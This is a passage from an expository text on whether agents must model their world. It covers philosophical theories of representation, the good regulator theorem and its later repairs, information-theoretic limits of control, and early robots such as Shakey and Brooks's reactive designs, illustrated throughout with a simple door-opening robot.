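William Ramsey argued in *Representation Reconsidered* (2007) that states like D do nothing that deserves the name "representation". A bright rectangle switches D on, and D switches the wheels on, much as pressing a button closes a circuit. Ramsey thought that a map or a simulation better deserves the name, because a system can use it as a stand-in for its target. The Cambridge thesis *The Mind as a Predictive Modelling Engine* revives Craik's idea of predictive models that rely on structural similarity to their targets, and combines it with his view of the brain as a regulator.

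Shea (2013) points out in *Millikan's Isomorphism Requirement* that whether an isomorphism exists depends on which elements we choose to pair, a point that recalls Newman's objection. Shea's later book therefore gives a role only to correspondences that a system exploits, meaning that it uses them in performing its task. A major example is the cognitive map in the rat's hippocampus, a brain region where particular cells fire when the rat is in particular places. Relations among these cells correspond to relations among the places, and this correspondence counts because the rat uses it to find its way.

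Cummins's distinction between content and target lets resemblance theorists explain error. Suppose the robot plans with the four-state model that leaves out the lamp. The model's structure determines what its states stand for, and the robot's use of the model determines the target, which is the actual state of the door and rooms. The reflection puts the model into the state (A, open) when the target is (A, closed). The model then wrongly predicts that the robot will arrive in room B. The distinction also applies to errors in the model's rules. A model in which pushes succeed half the time would be exactly right for some other door, and it is wrong only because the robot applies it to this one.

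But resemblance often fails to pick out a single content. Stampe's example was a photograph of Judy, who has an identical twin called Trudy. The photograph looks just as much like Trudy, but it is a picture of Judy because she was the one in front of the camera. The door robot's world has the same problem, because each action has the same effects in room A as in room B. If we swap the two rooms throughout the translation, every prediction will still come true. In the eight-state model we can also swap red and green, which makes four equally good translations. Structure determines which model states stand for an open door, because "move" has a different effect when the door is open, but it cannot determine which ones stand for being in room A. The link from the camera could do that, as could a reward that the robot receives only in room B, but using either means relying on information or function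 again.

### Supporting inferences

In *Rethinking mental representation through the epistemology of modeling*, Pesonen adopts *pragmatic inferentialism*, the view that a model represents a system to the extent that it lets its users draw useful inferences about that system. The model does not have to match the system. Users can study the model when the system itself is too large, distant or complex to study directly, which Pesonen calls *surrogate reasoning*. This view is close to Minsky's definition of a model for an observer.

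The main argument comes from scientific practice. Biologists learn from the Lotka–Volterra equations for predators and prey, even though the equations omit most of what happens in a real ecosystem and are literally false. A model only has to be adequate for its purpose, and extra accuracy can even make it harder to understand. Similarly, a robot whose model predicts that every push will succeed will be wrong about one push in five but still choose the best action in every state.

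An inferentialist would say the reflection causes an error because D supports the inference "moving will lead to room B", and that inference fails. If the robot's job were instead to photograph bright rectangles, the same state in response to the same reflection would be adequate. Pesonen accepts that basically anything can represent anything if it serves the user's purpose.

This is reasonable for scientific models, which have scientists to use them, but a robot has no separate user inside it. If the engineer's purposes count, the theory describes what D means to the engineer, who could also read a model into a simple regulator such as a thermostat. If the robot's own purposes count, something has to give it those purposes, most obviously selection or training. Inferentialists also have to say which inferences matter. Two robots with slightly different models would draw different conclusions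 from "the door is open", and a strict version of the theory would imply that they never mean the same thing by it. Pesonen answers that shared biology, environments and social norms keep meanings stable enough for practical purposes.

### Yudkowsky's four grades of binding

In *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (2002), the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky considers how much a correspondence between model and reality allows a system to do. He begins with the common definition of knowledge as a mapping between internal data structures and external reality, and warns that the mapping may exist only in the programmer's mind. He then distinguishes four increasingly strong kinds of *binding* between a model and reality.

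A *sensory binding* is "a mapping between cognitive content in the model and characteristics of external reality". D has a sensory binding with the door if D is usually on when the door is open and off when it is closed. This is the weakest grade of binding, and Yudkowsky sees no formal way to rule out spurious mappings without some test of usefulness. He also notes that a detailed match is much less likely to be a coincidence than a simple one. A tossed coin agrees with the door's position half the time, but a random black-and-white picture of ten pixels by ten will match a given one only about once in 10³⁰ tries. Even a detailed match may have a cause other than the obvious one. For example, what looks like an open doorway may be a sharp reflection of one.

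With a *predictive binding*, the model can correctly predict future events or, from the system's own point of view, its future sensory inputs. If the robot's model includes the lamp's alternation, it can predict green after red. This grade adds a way to detect errors in the model, since the next observation may differ from the predicted one. The system doesn't need to be able to affect what it predicts, and the robot can't affect the lamp.

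A *decisive binding* requires the model to predict the effects of several possible actions, so that the system can choose the one that best serves its goals. Behind a closed door, the robot compares "push", which has a 0.8 chance of opening the door, with "move" and "pull", which have none. The robot that follows the short policy also pushes, but without comparing actions, so the right choice alone does not prove that this binding exists. Choosing well requires knowledge of causes as well as signs. Yudkowsky points out that if C causes both A and B, then A may predict B well even though producing A by other means won't bring B about. For example, a bright rectangle is a good sign that the robot can get through, but using a torch to make one on the closed door would not open it.

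The strongest grade, a *manipulative binding*, exists when a system can describe a desirable future and invent a series of actions that leads to it. Choosing from a list works only when the list is short, and the robot's three actions combine into about 3.5 billion different sequences of 20 steps. The robot can avoid searching through them by reasoning backwards from the goal. To be in room B it must move through an open door, and to get an open door it must push. The same ability matters when a single action can vary continuously. If the robot could push with any amount of force, it could not test every amount in its model, and would have to work out the right force from the result it wanted.

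### Do the grades explain error?

Yudkowsky holds that beliefs are useful because they are true. He treats usefulness as a good test of truth, because it is harder to cheat, but not as the definition of truth. The four grades are therefore evidence that a correspondence exists, but they do not explain what it consists of. The definition of a sensory binding already includes the words "cognitive content", and a model can predict an event correctly only if something determines which event it predicted.

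The robot can check its predictions of sensory input without a theory of content, by comparing the image it expected with the image it received, but these checks don't settle what D stands for. On the sunny afternoon, the robot correctly predicts that the bright rectangle will stay where it is. A prediction fails only when the robot tries to move, and this failure can be explained in two ways. D may stand for an open door, in which case it is false on one in eleven of the runs on which it comes on. Or D may stand for a bright rectangle, in which case it is never false, but moving towards a bright rectangle fails one time in eleven. Both explanations give the first move the same chance of success.

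A model that represents the door and one that represents only the bright rectangle can make different predictions over two moves. The rectangle model, like the model that merged open and closed doors, treats the moves as independent, so it gives two failures in a row a probability of 1/121 instead of 1/11. To predict correctly, the robot needs an internal state that distinguishes an open door from a shiny closed one and lasts from one move to the next. Tests of prediction and action can therefore show that a model has to include the door, even when the camera image doesn't reveal whether the door is open.

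They do not show that D is the state that represents the door. D could be an accurate report of bright rectangles, and some other state, which changes after a failed move, could represent the door. To call D itself mistaken, we have to know what D is for. The most direct answer, from Millikan and Shea, is that training connected D to the wheels because the door was usually open when D was on. On the sunny afternoon, D was on but the door was closed.

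## Whether a good regulator must be a model

The robot's internal state D can stand for an open door without enabling the robot to predict what a push would do. An early theorem from cybernetics, the study of control in animals and machines, addresses whether success requires more than this kind of correspondence. It concerns *regulators*, which are systems that act to keep outcomes within a wanted range despite disturbances. Examples include a thermostat and the part of a cow's brain that keeps its blood warm.

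### Requisite variety

In the 1950s the English psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby proved a limit on what any regulator can do, which he named the *law of requisite variety*. Suppose a regulator faces one of three disturbances, s₁, s₂ or s₃, and answers with one of three responses. This table fixes the outcome:

| | r₁ | r₂ | r₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| s₁ | a | b | d |
| s₂ | b | a | c |
| s₃ | c | d | a |

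No column contains the same outcome twice, so a regulator that always gives the same response turns the three disturbances into three different outcomes. With two responses it can reduce the outcomes to two, for example by using r₂ against s₂ and r₁ against the others, which leaves a and c. It needs all three responses to hold the outcome constant. Ashby's phrase for this is "only variety can destroy variety." In any table of this sort, the number of different outcomes is at least the number of disturbances divided by the number of responses.

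Entropy gives a version of the law that takes account of probabilities. The entropy of the outcome Z, in bits, is

H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log₂ p(z)

Entropy is zero if one outcome is certain and log₂ 3, about 1.58 bits, if three are equally likely. In our table, the response and the outcome together determine the disturbance, so the disturbance's entropy, H(S), cannot exceed the sum of the response's entropy, H(R), and the outcome's, H(Z). Therefore H(Z) ≥ H(S) − H(R), and a regulator with little variety in its responses must leave much of the disturbance's variety in the outcomes.

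The law limits what a regulator can achieve with a given repertoire, but a large repertoire isn't enough. A regulator that chose among its three responses at random would have all the variety it needed but would regulate nothing, because regulation requires matching responses to disturbances. Outcome a is the only one that appears in every row, so the regulator can keep the outcome constant only by answering s₁ with r₁, s₂ with r₂ and s₃ with r₃.

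### Conant and Ashby's theorem

Conant and Ashby argued in 1970 that this kind of matching makes the regulator a model of what it regulates. They wanted to show that building a model is necessary rather than optional. If they were right, an engineer planning to control the traffic around an airport could start on a model without worrying that the work would be wasted, and neurophysiologists would know that every successful brain must model its environment.

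In Conant and Ashby's set-up, disturbances D affect a system S, a regulator R responds, and R and S together determine the outcome Z. When a hunter shoots at a pheasant, D includes the angle of the bird's flight and the wind, S covers the movements of the bird and the gun, R is what happens in the hunter's brain, and Z is a hit or a miss. Conant and Ashby considered judging a regulator by whether Z falls in a set of good outcomes, or by its average distance from a target. They chose entropy because it also works for outcomes that we can classify but not measure, such as the species of fish in a trawl. A regulator is *optimal* if it makes the entropy of Z, H(Z), as small as possible.

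The proof treats the regulator as a set of probabilities P(r | s), one for each response r in each state s of the system. It assumes that the probabilities of the states are fixed and that r and s together determine the outcome z.

In each state, every response that an optimal regulator ever gives must lead to the same outcome. Suppose instead that in some state it sometimes gives a response that leads to outcome z₁ and sometimes one that leads to a different outcome, z₂. Shifting some probability from one response to the other makes one outcome more likely overall and the other less likely by the same amount. If we shift it towards whichever outcome is already more common, the two probabilities become more unequal, which always lowers entropy. But an optimal regulator already has the lowest entropy possible, so there can be no such state.

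For example, suppose the three disturbances in the table are equally likely, and the regulator responds correctly to s₂ and s₃ but chooses between r₁ and r₂ by coin toss when s₁ occurs. Outcome a then has probability 5/6 and b has 1/6, so the entropy is 0.65 bits. If the regulator always chooses r₁ for s₁, the entropy drops to zero.

A regulator may still vary its response to a state when several responses lead to the same outcome. Keeping only one of them doesn't change H(Z). Doing this for every state leaves each with exactly one response, so r = h(s) for some function h. Conant and Ashby call such a regulator the simplest optimal one, and they call it a model because its actions are the system's states mapped by h.

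### What the proof leaves out

In *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, Wentworth (2021) wrote that the 1970 paper may have "the most misleading title and summary I have ever seen on a math paper". The main problem is the word "model". If we change the table so that r₁ yields outcome a against all three disturbances, a regulator can achieve zero entropy by always giving r₁ and ignoring the system. Its response is a constant function of the state, so it still counts as a model. The regulator that matches responses to disturbances also still works, and the theorem gives no reason to prefer either, because "simplest" here means only that the regulator has no needless randomness.

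The door robot's short policy also qualifies, since its action is a function of the state. But the mapping h only has to link states to responses at a single moment. A homomorphism must also preserve how one state leads to another, which allows a model to predict. Someone who watched the robot's actions could work out whether the door was open, but not how often a push succeeds.

Another problem is that the paper's proof doesn't match its diagrams. In the diagrams, the regulator gets information about the disturbance by some route, but the proof uses P(r | s), which assumes the regulator has the exact state of the system. Wentworth points out that a regulator that copied its input to its output would then count as a model of an arbitrarily complex system. The theorem therefore leaves out inferring the state from imperfect evidence, which seems to be most of what modelling involves.

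A regulator can also minimize entropy by consistently producing a bad outcome. If outcome a in the table were a fire, the regulator that produced it every time would still be optimal. By the same measure, a thermostat that held a bedroom at 60°C would be better than one that let it drift between 19°C and 21°C. Conant and Ashby's earlier criterion, a set of good outcomes, avoids this problem, but their proof does not use it.

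### When memory must hold the posterior

Wentworth's first repair is to give the regulator an observation X instead of the state S itself. If X is enough to determine S, the original proof still works and gives a more interesting result, that the response depends only on S, whatever else X contains. For cases where X leaves the state uncertain, he replaces the goal of low entropy with high *expected utility*, a score for each outcome averaged over the probabilities. The regulator then chooses based on the *posterior* P(S | X), the probability of each state given the observation. If two observations give the same posterior, the regulator has no reason to treat them differently.

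For a door robot without a door sensor, the posterior is its belief state. The robot should push if it learns that the door is closed, whether from an engineer or from a failed move.

This shows that the best regulator behaves *as if* it first worked out the posterior and then discarded the observation. A stored list pairing each observation with a response would behave the same way. To rule out such a list, Wentworth adds a delay. The regulator receives X but may keep only a memory, M. It later receives a second input, Y, which determines its task, and it must respond using only M and Y. Storing information uses resources, so M should hold as little as possible without making the regulator do worse.

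Suppose the sensorless robot starts behind a closed door, pushes zero, one or two times, and then shuts down for the night. The probability that the door is open is then 0, 0.8 or 0.96. In the morning, the robot receives a card with a number c. It can try to move, which earns 1 if the door is open and nothing if it is closed, or stay where it is and earn c. Moving is better whenever the probability of an open door is greater than c. If every card has 0.5 on it, the robot needs only one bit of memory, because 0.8 and 0.96 both call for moving. If some cards have 0.9 instead, then on those cards it must move after two pushes but stay after one, so M needs exactly three values, one for each posterior. The colour of the lamp the night before doesn't affect the best choice for any card, so the smallest sufficient memory leaves it out.

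The general proof has the same two halves. Observations with the same posterior lead to the same best strategy, so a minimal memory must not distinguish them. If the tasks are varied enough that any two different posteriors call for different responses to at least one task, the memory must distinguish observations that lead to different posteriors. M therefore corresponds one to one with the posterior.

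This result fits the title "every good regulator must be a model" much better, because it concerns what the regulator stores as well as what it does. But it also requires much more of the regulator, which must be exactly optimal and have exactly minimal memory. A regulator with memory to spare could just store X. The result doesn't show that neural networks trained on complex, open-ended tasks will build and use models of their environments, as one reader of Wentworth's post concluded, because trained networks are rarely optimal and nothing forces them to store as little as possible. The theorem also doesn't specify the encoding, so a memory might hold the posterior in a form that an investigator could barely recognise.

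M holds a posterior over *states*. The robot with the cards needs to remember how likely the door is to be open, but it doesn't need to remember that pushes work 80% of the time once it has used that figure. It would have to store information about pushes only if their success rate were uncertain, the evening's experience gave evidence about it, and some of the morning's tasks depended on it.

### Entropy again, with imperfect knowledge

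Wentworth was unsure whether his result about posteriors would also hold for entropy, where the best choice in one situation can depend on what happens in others. Suppose a regulator can guarantee either x or y in one situation but can produce only y in another. To minimise entropy, it should choose y in the first situation so that the outcome is the same in both. To maximise expected utility, it can pick the best response to each observation separately.

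*A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* (2025) shows that a regulator doesn't need randomness to minimize the entropy of outcomes. Suppose a regulator that receives observation x gives response r₁ with probability q and r₂ otherwise. The overall distribution of outcomes is then a mixture of the distributions it would get by always choosing r₁ at x and by always choosing r₂. The entropy of a mixture is at least the weighted average of the entropies of its parts, and it is strictly greater if the parts differ. So at least one of the pure choices gives entropy no higher than the mixture's, and strictly lower if the two distributions differ. If they are the same, randomizing makes no difference.

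The same argument applies when two observations have the same posterior but receive different responses. We can merge them into a single observation at which the regulator in effect randomises. We already know that randomising either raises the entropy or serves no purpose, so a good regulator's response depends only on the posterior. The proof also allows chance to affect the outcome after the regulator has responded, and it does not rely on Conant and Ashby's assumption that all optimal regulators produce the same distribution of outcomes.

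The post describes its theorem as behavioural, not structural. The theorem restricts how a regulator's responses depend on its observations, but implies nothing about the regulator's internals except that they can produce that behaviour. The post also defends low entropy as one component of success. A thermostat could keep a room at 25°C on average while the temperature varied evenly between −25°C and 75°C, so keeping a narrow range is often necessary for achieving a goal, though not sufficient.

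### The thermostat

In the comments on that post, a reader objected that an ordinary thermostat keeps a room at the temperature the user sets "without modelling or learning anything". It switches the heating on when the room is too cold and off when it is warm enough. It has no information about the weather, the walls or the power of the boiler, and it would work much the same with a boiler twice as powerful. It senses the outcome instead of the disturbance, and the diagram behind the theorem does not allow the regulator to sense the outcome.

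Conant and Ashby knew about regulators like this and called them *error-controlled*. A cow has one in its brain that makes its body generate more heat when its blood cools. But the blood has to cool first, so some variation always gets through. The cow also has nerves in its skin that detect cold air and start the heating before the blood temperature changes. Conant and Ashby called this *cause-controlled* regulation and considered it superior, because in principle it can reduce the variation to zero.

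Strictly speaking, the thermostat is not a counterexample to their theorem, which applies only to optimal regulators. A thermostat lets the temperature vary a little, so it may not be optimal. But it is a counterexample to the paper's title on any ordinary reading of "good", because it doesn't have to predict what the heating will do. It can measure the result and correct it. The interesting cases are therefore those where correcting errors after they occur isn't good enough.

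### Cancelling a regular disturbance

Suppose the door robot has to stand on a mark, but the motor that drives the lamp shakes the floor. Each step, the shaking shifts the robot by d, which is +1 cm when the lamp is red and −1 cm when it is green. The robot can't see the lamp. It can measure only its own distance from the mark, e, and make a correction, u, so that its next distance is

e′ = e + u + d

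A thermostat-like controller would set u = −e to cancel the error it finds. By the time it corrects one shift, the next has happened, so its next error equals d and the robot is always 1 cm off the mark, on alternating sides.

A better controller also stores a number, w. It sets u = −e − w, measures the new error e′, and then replaces w with −(w + e′). The new error is d − w, so w + e′ equals d, the shift that has just occurred, and reversing its sign gives the next shift. From any starting point, the robot reaches its mark within two steps and stays there. Its sensor then always reads zero, while w keeps alternating between +1 and −1 in time with a lamp that the robot has never sensed.

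This is an example of the *internal model principle*, which Francis and Wonham proved for linear systems in 1976. A controller that completely cancels a continuing disturbance has to generate a matching signal itself, because it has no error left to react to. The signal matches only that disturbance. If the lamp stuck on red and the floor pushed the robot the same way at every step, this controller would leave the robot 2 cm off its mark, twice as far as the simple controller would.

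Baltieri, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle*, set out the assumptions behind a more general version. The environment must run by itself, as the lamp does. The whole system must reach its target states from any starting point and remain there. Once it has, the controller must also run by itself, with no influence from what it controls. Each state of the environment must then occur with exactly one state of the whole system. Under these conditions, a homomorphism maps the environment onto the controller. In the example, it maps red to w = +1 and green to w = −1.

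Unlike Conant and Ashby's mapping, this one preserves change over time. But Baltieri and colleagues regard the last two assumptions as strong. If random bumps also moved the robot, its controller would have to keep reacting to them even within an acceptable margin of error, so it would never run by itself. They find the final assumption hard to motivate. Without it, the controller still models the whole system of environment, robot and controller, but not necessarily the environment alone.

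The principle doesn't exclude trivial models either. If the robot gripped the floor so well that the shaking never moved it, a controller with only one state would meet every condition, and the homomorphism would map both red and green to that state. As with requisite variety, the regulator needs internal structure only when the rest of the system doesn't absorb the disturbance.

### Beliefs attributed by an observer

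Baltieri and colleagues also show that we can read such a homomorphism backwards. Each controller state then stands for the set of environment states that map to it, as though the controller believed the environment was in one of them. In the shaking example, w = +1 amounts to the belief that the lamp is red. These beliefs change without observations, which is unusual for beliefs. Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, develop the idea into a theorem that covers regulators that depend on their sensors, including thermostats.

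In their definition of success, an observer chooses a *good set* of combinations of agent state and environment state. The agent is a good regulator if some non-empty collection of combinations within the good set is closed, meaning that once the agent and environment are in it, they never leave. Their proof covers deterministic systems that change in discrete steps. The agent need not be optimal or observe the whole environment.

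A thermostat with two states, ON and OFF, controls a room that warms by one degree a minute when heated and cools by one degree a minute otherwise. It switches to ON when its sensor reports 19°C or less, switches to OFF at 21°C or more, and otherwise keeps its current state. The good set is every combination of thermostat state and room temperature in which the room is between 18°C and 22°C. If the thermostat is ON at 19°C, the room warms to 20°C and then 21°C, where the thermostat switches OFF. The room then cools to 20°C and then 19°C, where the thermostat switches ON and the cycle repeats. The four combinations in this cycle form a closed collection.

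We can interpret each state of the thermostat as the belief that the room has one of the temperatures that occur with that state in the cycle. ON means "19°C or 20°C" and OFF means "20°C or 21°C". These beliefs change as a reasoner's should. Someone who believed the room was at 19°C or 20°C and heated it for a minute would expect 20°C or 21°C. A "21 or more" signal would leave only 21°C, which is consistent with the new state, OFF. No signal would leave only 20°C, which is consistent with ON. The thermostat's new belief is sometimes vaguer than the evidence justifies, but the theorem allows this kind of forgetting.

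The general proof uses the same check. If a combination of agent state and environment state belongs to the closed collection, the next combination does too, so the environment's next state is always among those that the agent's next state stands for. Since the collection lies within the good set, the agent also always "believes" that its goal is satisfied. Every good regulator can therefore be interpreted as updating beliefs about its actual environment.

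However, Virgo and colleagues say that the interpretation depends partly on the observer, as a model does for Minsky. The observer decides where the agent ends and the environment begins, what the agent is trying to do, and which closed collection to use. Our thermostat has a larger closed collection in which ON goes with any temperature from 18 to 21 and OFF with any from 19 to 22. Those beliefs are just as consistent as the narrower ones, and nothing in the thermostat makes one set correct. The patterns that make the interpretations possible are real features of the system, but the observer also supplies the rule that a heated room warms by one degree a minute.

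The theorem applies even to a doorstop, which has only one state, so the "belief" attributed to it about the door never changes. Virgo and colleagues call such a model trivial. At the other extreme is a detective who follows clues and rules out suspects, whose attributed beliefs would follow the detective's real knowledge of the case. They conclude that any theorem of the form "every good regulator has a model" has to account for both cases, and they reject Conant and Ashby's advice that designers should always begin by building a model. Since their theorem shows that a model can always be attributed to a good regulator, attributing one tells us little about a particular regulator. How much the attributed beliefs vary with the regulator's internal state matters more, but Virgo and colleagues do not yet have a measure of that.

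### One bit of information for one bit of control

A result from physics does supply a number. Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control* (2000), compare controllers that act without information about the system's state, called *open-loop*, with *closed-loop* ones that use such information. They measure the information by *mutual information*, I(X; C) = H(X) − H(X | C), which is how much knowing the action C reduces uncertainty about the initial state X. If the controller's action changes the state to X′, the reduction in entropy, ΔH = H(X) − H(X′), obeys

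ΔH ≤ ΔH_open + I(X; C)

where ΔH_open is the largest reduction that any open-loop controller could achieve from any initial distribution of states. Each bit of information about the state therefore buys at most one bit of entropy reduction beyond what was available without it.

In the simplest example, the system is a single bit and the controller can leave it alone or flip it. The controller can't reduce the bit's entropy without information about it. If the bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1 and the controller can read it, that one bit of information lets the controller set it to 0 every time, which reduces the entropy by exactly one bit. In a chaotic system, where every available action magnifies small uncertainties, ΔH_open, the largest entropy reduction possible without information about the system's state, is negative. If uncertainty doubles at each step, a controller has to gather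 at least one bit per step to stop it growing.

The proof rests on an observation that Touchette and Lloyd develop in *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*: a closed-loop controller is equivalent to a collection of open-loop ones. Take all the occasions on which it chooses a particular action c. On those occasions it does just what an open-loop controller that always chose c would do, except that the initial states have the distribution P(x | c). So on those occasions the entropy falls by at most ΔH_open. Averaging over the actions gives

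H(X | C) − H(X′ | C) ≤ ΔH_open

Adding I(X; C) to both sides turns H(X | C) into H(X). Since H(X′) is at least H(X′ | C), the bound follows.

The same reasoning applies to the table of disturbances and responses. In the original table, no column repeats an outcome, so a fixed response removes no entropy and ΔH_open is zero. Holding the outcome constant against three equally likely disturbances therefore requires log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits, of information about them. Matching each response to its disturbance provides exactly that amount. In the altered table, always giving r₁ removes all 1.58 bits, so the bound requires no information about the disturbances. The bound distinguishes a regulator that has to track the system from one that can ignore it, which Conant and Ashby's theorem fails to do. It also sharpens the law of requisite variety, because it measures how much the responses depend on the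 disturbances and not just how varied the responses are.

*Proof Explained*, a post on the theorem, treats it as a way to infer something about an agent from its success. If a policy reduces entropy by more than ΔH_open, its actions must carry at least as much information about the environment's state as the excess reduction. An observer can infer this without looking inside the agent or even recording its actions.

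The inference can be weak, though. In one of the post's examples, the environment is a random string of five binary digits. If the agent submits the same string, the environment changes to 00000; otherwise it stays the same. An open-loop agent, which can't see the string, can reduce the entropy by at most one bit. An agent that sees the first four digits and always guesses 1 for the last reduces it by 2.17 bits, from 5 to 2.83. The bound therefore shows that this agent's actions carry at least 1.17 bits of information about the string, but they actually carry four. Testing the agent only on strings that end in 1 raises the bound to three bits.

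The bound can also fail completely because, like Conant and Ashby's theorem, it measures regulation by entropy. Suppose we add a fourth response to the original table, one that wrecks the machine and always produces outcome d. An open-loop controller can then remove all the entropy by wrecking the machine every time, so ΔH_open rises to 1.58 bits and the bound no longer requires any information. But a regulator that must produce outcome a still has to match its responses to the disturbances exactly as before.

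Even when the bound is tight, it measures only information about the state. A robot may know that the door is closed and still choose the wrong action, because the right choice also depends on what each action does. *Proof Explained* lists as an open problem whether a similar theorem could be used to detect a policy that models the environment's dynamics. Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026), in *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, prove a result of this kind for agents that collect rewards over many steps. They start by treating every possible transition function as equally likely, then ask how much someone learns about the environment from seeing the best policy for it.

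In an environment with n states and m actions, learning which policy is best gives exactly n log₂ m bits of information about the environment, for any rewards that are not the same in every state. There are mⁿ policies that pick one action in each state. Relabelling the actions in a state turns an environment where one policy is best into an equally likely environment where another is best. The policies therefore divide the possible environments into mⁿ equally likely groups, and learning which policy is best narrows the environment down to one group.

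For an environment with the door robot's eight states and three actions, this comes to 12.7 bits, which is the space needed to write down the policy as one of three actions for each of eight states. The transition function has 168 probabilities that can vary independently, and each could take endless digits to specify. An optimal policy for one goal carries only enough information about what actions do to identify the best action in each state. The robot's policy shows that pushing is the best action at a closed door, but it would be the same whether pushes worked 80% of the time or 30%.

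## Explicit models in early AI, and the case for doing without them

A group at the Stanford Research Institute (SRI) in California had already built a robot around a model of its world when Conant and Ashby told engineers in 1970 that work on a model would not be wasted. Most AI researchers of the time would have approved of the robot's design. *Some Philosophical Problems from the Standpoint of Artificial Intelligence* (McCarthy and Hayes, 1969) held that a program can act intelligently only if it has a general representation of the world in which to interpret its inputs.

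### One cycle of Shakey

SRI's robot, Shakey, was a wheeled vehicle with a television camera, a range-finder and whisker-like touch sensors. A radio link connected it to a computer that filled part of a room. *Shakey the Robot* (Nilsson, 1984) reprints the project's technical reports, which describe Shakey's world model as a list of logical statements. For example, INROOM(BOX2, RCLK) meant that box 2 was in the room with the clock on the wall. The list for the main demonstration was large for its time, beginning with 170 statements about walls, doors, rooms, boxes and the robot itself.

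The camera supplied some of these statements. To locate a box, Shakey pointed the camera at the box's approximate position and took a picture. A program used the existing model to work out where the wall should meet the floor in the picture, and erased everything above that line. It then divided the rest into regions, picked out the floor and the faces of the box, and found the corners where they met. It used geometry to convert these corners into coordinates for the model. SRI had made the job easier by painting the boxes in plain colours and nearly eliminating shadows. Even so, at steep angles, a simpler program for checking the path ahead mistook the texture of the floor tiles for obstacles.

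A planning program called STRIPS then searched for actions that would make a goal statement true. It described each action in three parts: the *preconditions* that must hold beforehand, a *delete list* of statements to remove from the model, and an *add list* of statements to put in. For the door robot, "move" from room A has the preconditions INROOM(ROBOT, A) and OPEN(DOOR). It deletes the first and adds INROOM(ROBOT, B). If the goal is to be in room B and the door is closed, STRIPS finds that "move" would add the goal statement but that the precondition OPEN(DOOR) is missing. It makes OPEN(DOOR) a subgoal, finds that "push" would add it, and returns the plan "push, move".

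In the demonstration, which SRI filmed, Shakey's task was to block a doorway with box 2. STRIPS planned a route through a room whose contents the model listed as unknown. The experimenters put another box in front of that room's far door. The camera programs detected the box, measured it, named it BOX3 and added a statement that it blocked the door. PLANEX, the program that carried out plans, then found a version of the plan that went through a different door.

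STRIPS treated every action as certain to work, so it had no probability of success like the door robot's 0.8. PLANEX made up for this by checking the model after each action and, among the steps whose requirements were met, choosing the one closest to the goal. If a push failed, it would call for another, and if someone had already opened the door, it would skip the push. Shakey's programs also increased the estimated error in the robot's position after every movement. When the error grew too large, the camera photographed a doorjamb or other landmark and a program corrected the estimated position.

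### The frame problem

After a push opens the door, a program has to record that the door is open and work out what has happened to everything else. We find it obvious that the push leaves the robot in the same room and doesn't disturb the lamp's cycle, but in classical logic neither follows from "the door is open after a push". This is the *frame problem*, which was originally the challenge of describing the effects of actions in logic without listing all their obvious non-effects (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *The Frame Problem*).

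The non-effects soon outnumber the effects. The door robot has three actions and three properties (room, door and lamp), which make nine action-property pairs. "Move" can change the room, and "push" and "pull" can change the door. Each of the other six pairs needs its own statement, or *frame axiom*, such as "pushing does not change the robot's room". With 100 actions and 1,000 properties, a programmer might have to write nearly 100,000 frame axioms.

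The natural remedy is a general rule that things stay as they are unless there is evidence to the contrary. Classical logic cannot express this rule, because adding a premise never removes a conclusion, and the rule's conclusions must be withdrawn when an exception turns up. Logicians developed systems that allow this, and according to the Encyclopedia, this technical version of the problem is more or less solved, after much difficulty.

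STRIPS dealt with the frame problem outside logic, by keeping every statement in the model that an action's delete list doesn't cover. That gives the right answer for the robot's room but the wrong one for the lamp, which alternates between red and green. The statement that the lamp is red would stay in the model after the push, even though the lamp had turned green. The programmer could fix this by adding the colour change to every action, or by describing the lamp as "red on even-numbered steps", which stays true whatever the robot does. So whether it is safe to assume that things stay the same depends on the model's vocabulary. Jerry Fodor made this point by defining a particle as a "fridgeon" whenever his fridge is switched on, so that turning the fridge on or off changes a fact about every particle in the universe.

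Indirect effects are harder to handle. If a robot takes a cup out of a cupboard, a spoon in the cup comes too. Shakey's programmers faced a small version of this problem when the robot drove away from a box, which made "the robot is next to the box" false. They stored each such statement with the basic facts it depended on. When the system next looked up the statement, it deleted it if any of those facts had been removed. This works if a programmer has foreseen the dependencies. Philosophers raised the wider problem of how a robot with a vast store of beliefs could identify which ones to reconsider after an action. Hubert Dreyfus argued that rules of relevance would not help, since relevance depends on context and the robot would need further rules to recognise the context.

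### Brooks's argument

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at MIT, proposed doing without the statements. His argument in *Intelligence without representation* (1991) began with evolution. Life took roughly three billion years to get from single cells to insects, but humans have had writing for only about 5,000 years. Brooks inferred that moving around and surviving in a changing environment is the hard part of intelligence, and that reasoning is fairly easy to add afterward. In his view, AI researchers had been working on the easy part and avoiding the hard part by giving their programs tidy descriptions or, as with Shakey's painted boxes, tidy surroundings.

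Brooks then claimed that simple layers, each linking sensors to motors, are enough for robust behaviour. His robot Allen had a ring of sonar sensors. Its bottom layer steered it away from nearby objects, a second layer made it wander by choosing a new direction every few seconds, and a third sent it towards distant places. He got each layer working before he added the next. A higher layer could override signals in a lower one, but the lower one worked without it, so Allen could still avoid people if the exploring layer failed. In a Shakey-style system, by contrast, a mistake in the camera program passes into the model and from there into the plan.

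A later robot, Herbert, wandered around MIT's offices collecting drinks cans. Its arm reached out when its wheels stopped turning, and its hand closed when something interrupted a beam between its fingers. Herbert had no central record to signal to the hand that the arm had found a can. If a person put a can in its hand, Herbert carried on as if it had picked the can up from a desk.

Brooks argued that explicit models are slow to build and soon out of date. Shakey's camera needed about ten seconds to warm up before it could take a picture. Suppose passers-by close the door robot's door with probability 0.1 at each step and nobody reopens it. If the robot correctly records that the door is open, that record has a 0.35 chance of still being true ten steps later. A robot that looks at the door before each action doesn't have this problem. Brooks therefore advised roboticists to use the world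 as its own model and keep sensing it. Looking back on the paper, Jordanous (2020) summarises Brooks's alternative as layers of reactive behaviour that operate independently of each other, in environments not engineered for the robot.

### Vehicles and evolved agents

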